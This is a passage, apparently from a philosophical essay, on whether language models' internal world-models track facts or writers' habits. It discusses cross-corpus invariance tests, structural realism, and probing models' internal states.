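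Researchers could also vary the training text. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) connects truth with mechanisms that stay the same when conditions change, and relates this idea to structural realism. By this standard, a model's layout of French towns should stay the same whether the model learns from novels, timetables or German newspapers. If the layout followed writers' habits, it should change when those habits do.

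But models should differ where the facts differ. Models trained on Canadian and Australian text should both put the months in calendar order, but the Canadian model should connect skiing with January and the Australian model with July. Agreement about skiing would suggest that one of them had learned from the wrong text. A realist should look for agreement that follows the facts when the facts and writers' habits vary independently.

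*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that agreement between models can't fix what they represent, and that a stronger hypothesis may require examining how models use their states in tasks. If a language model and a radar network agreed about the village, we would know that the language model had the structure of the landscape, but we would still need an experiment on its internal states, like the one Williams proposes, to find out whether it was using that structure.
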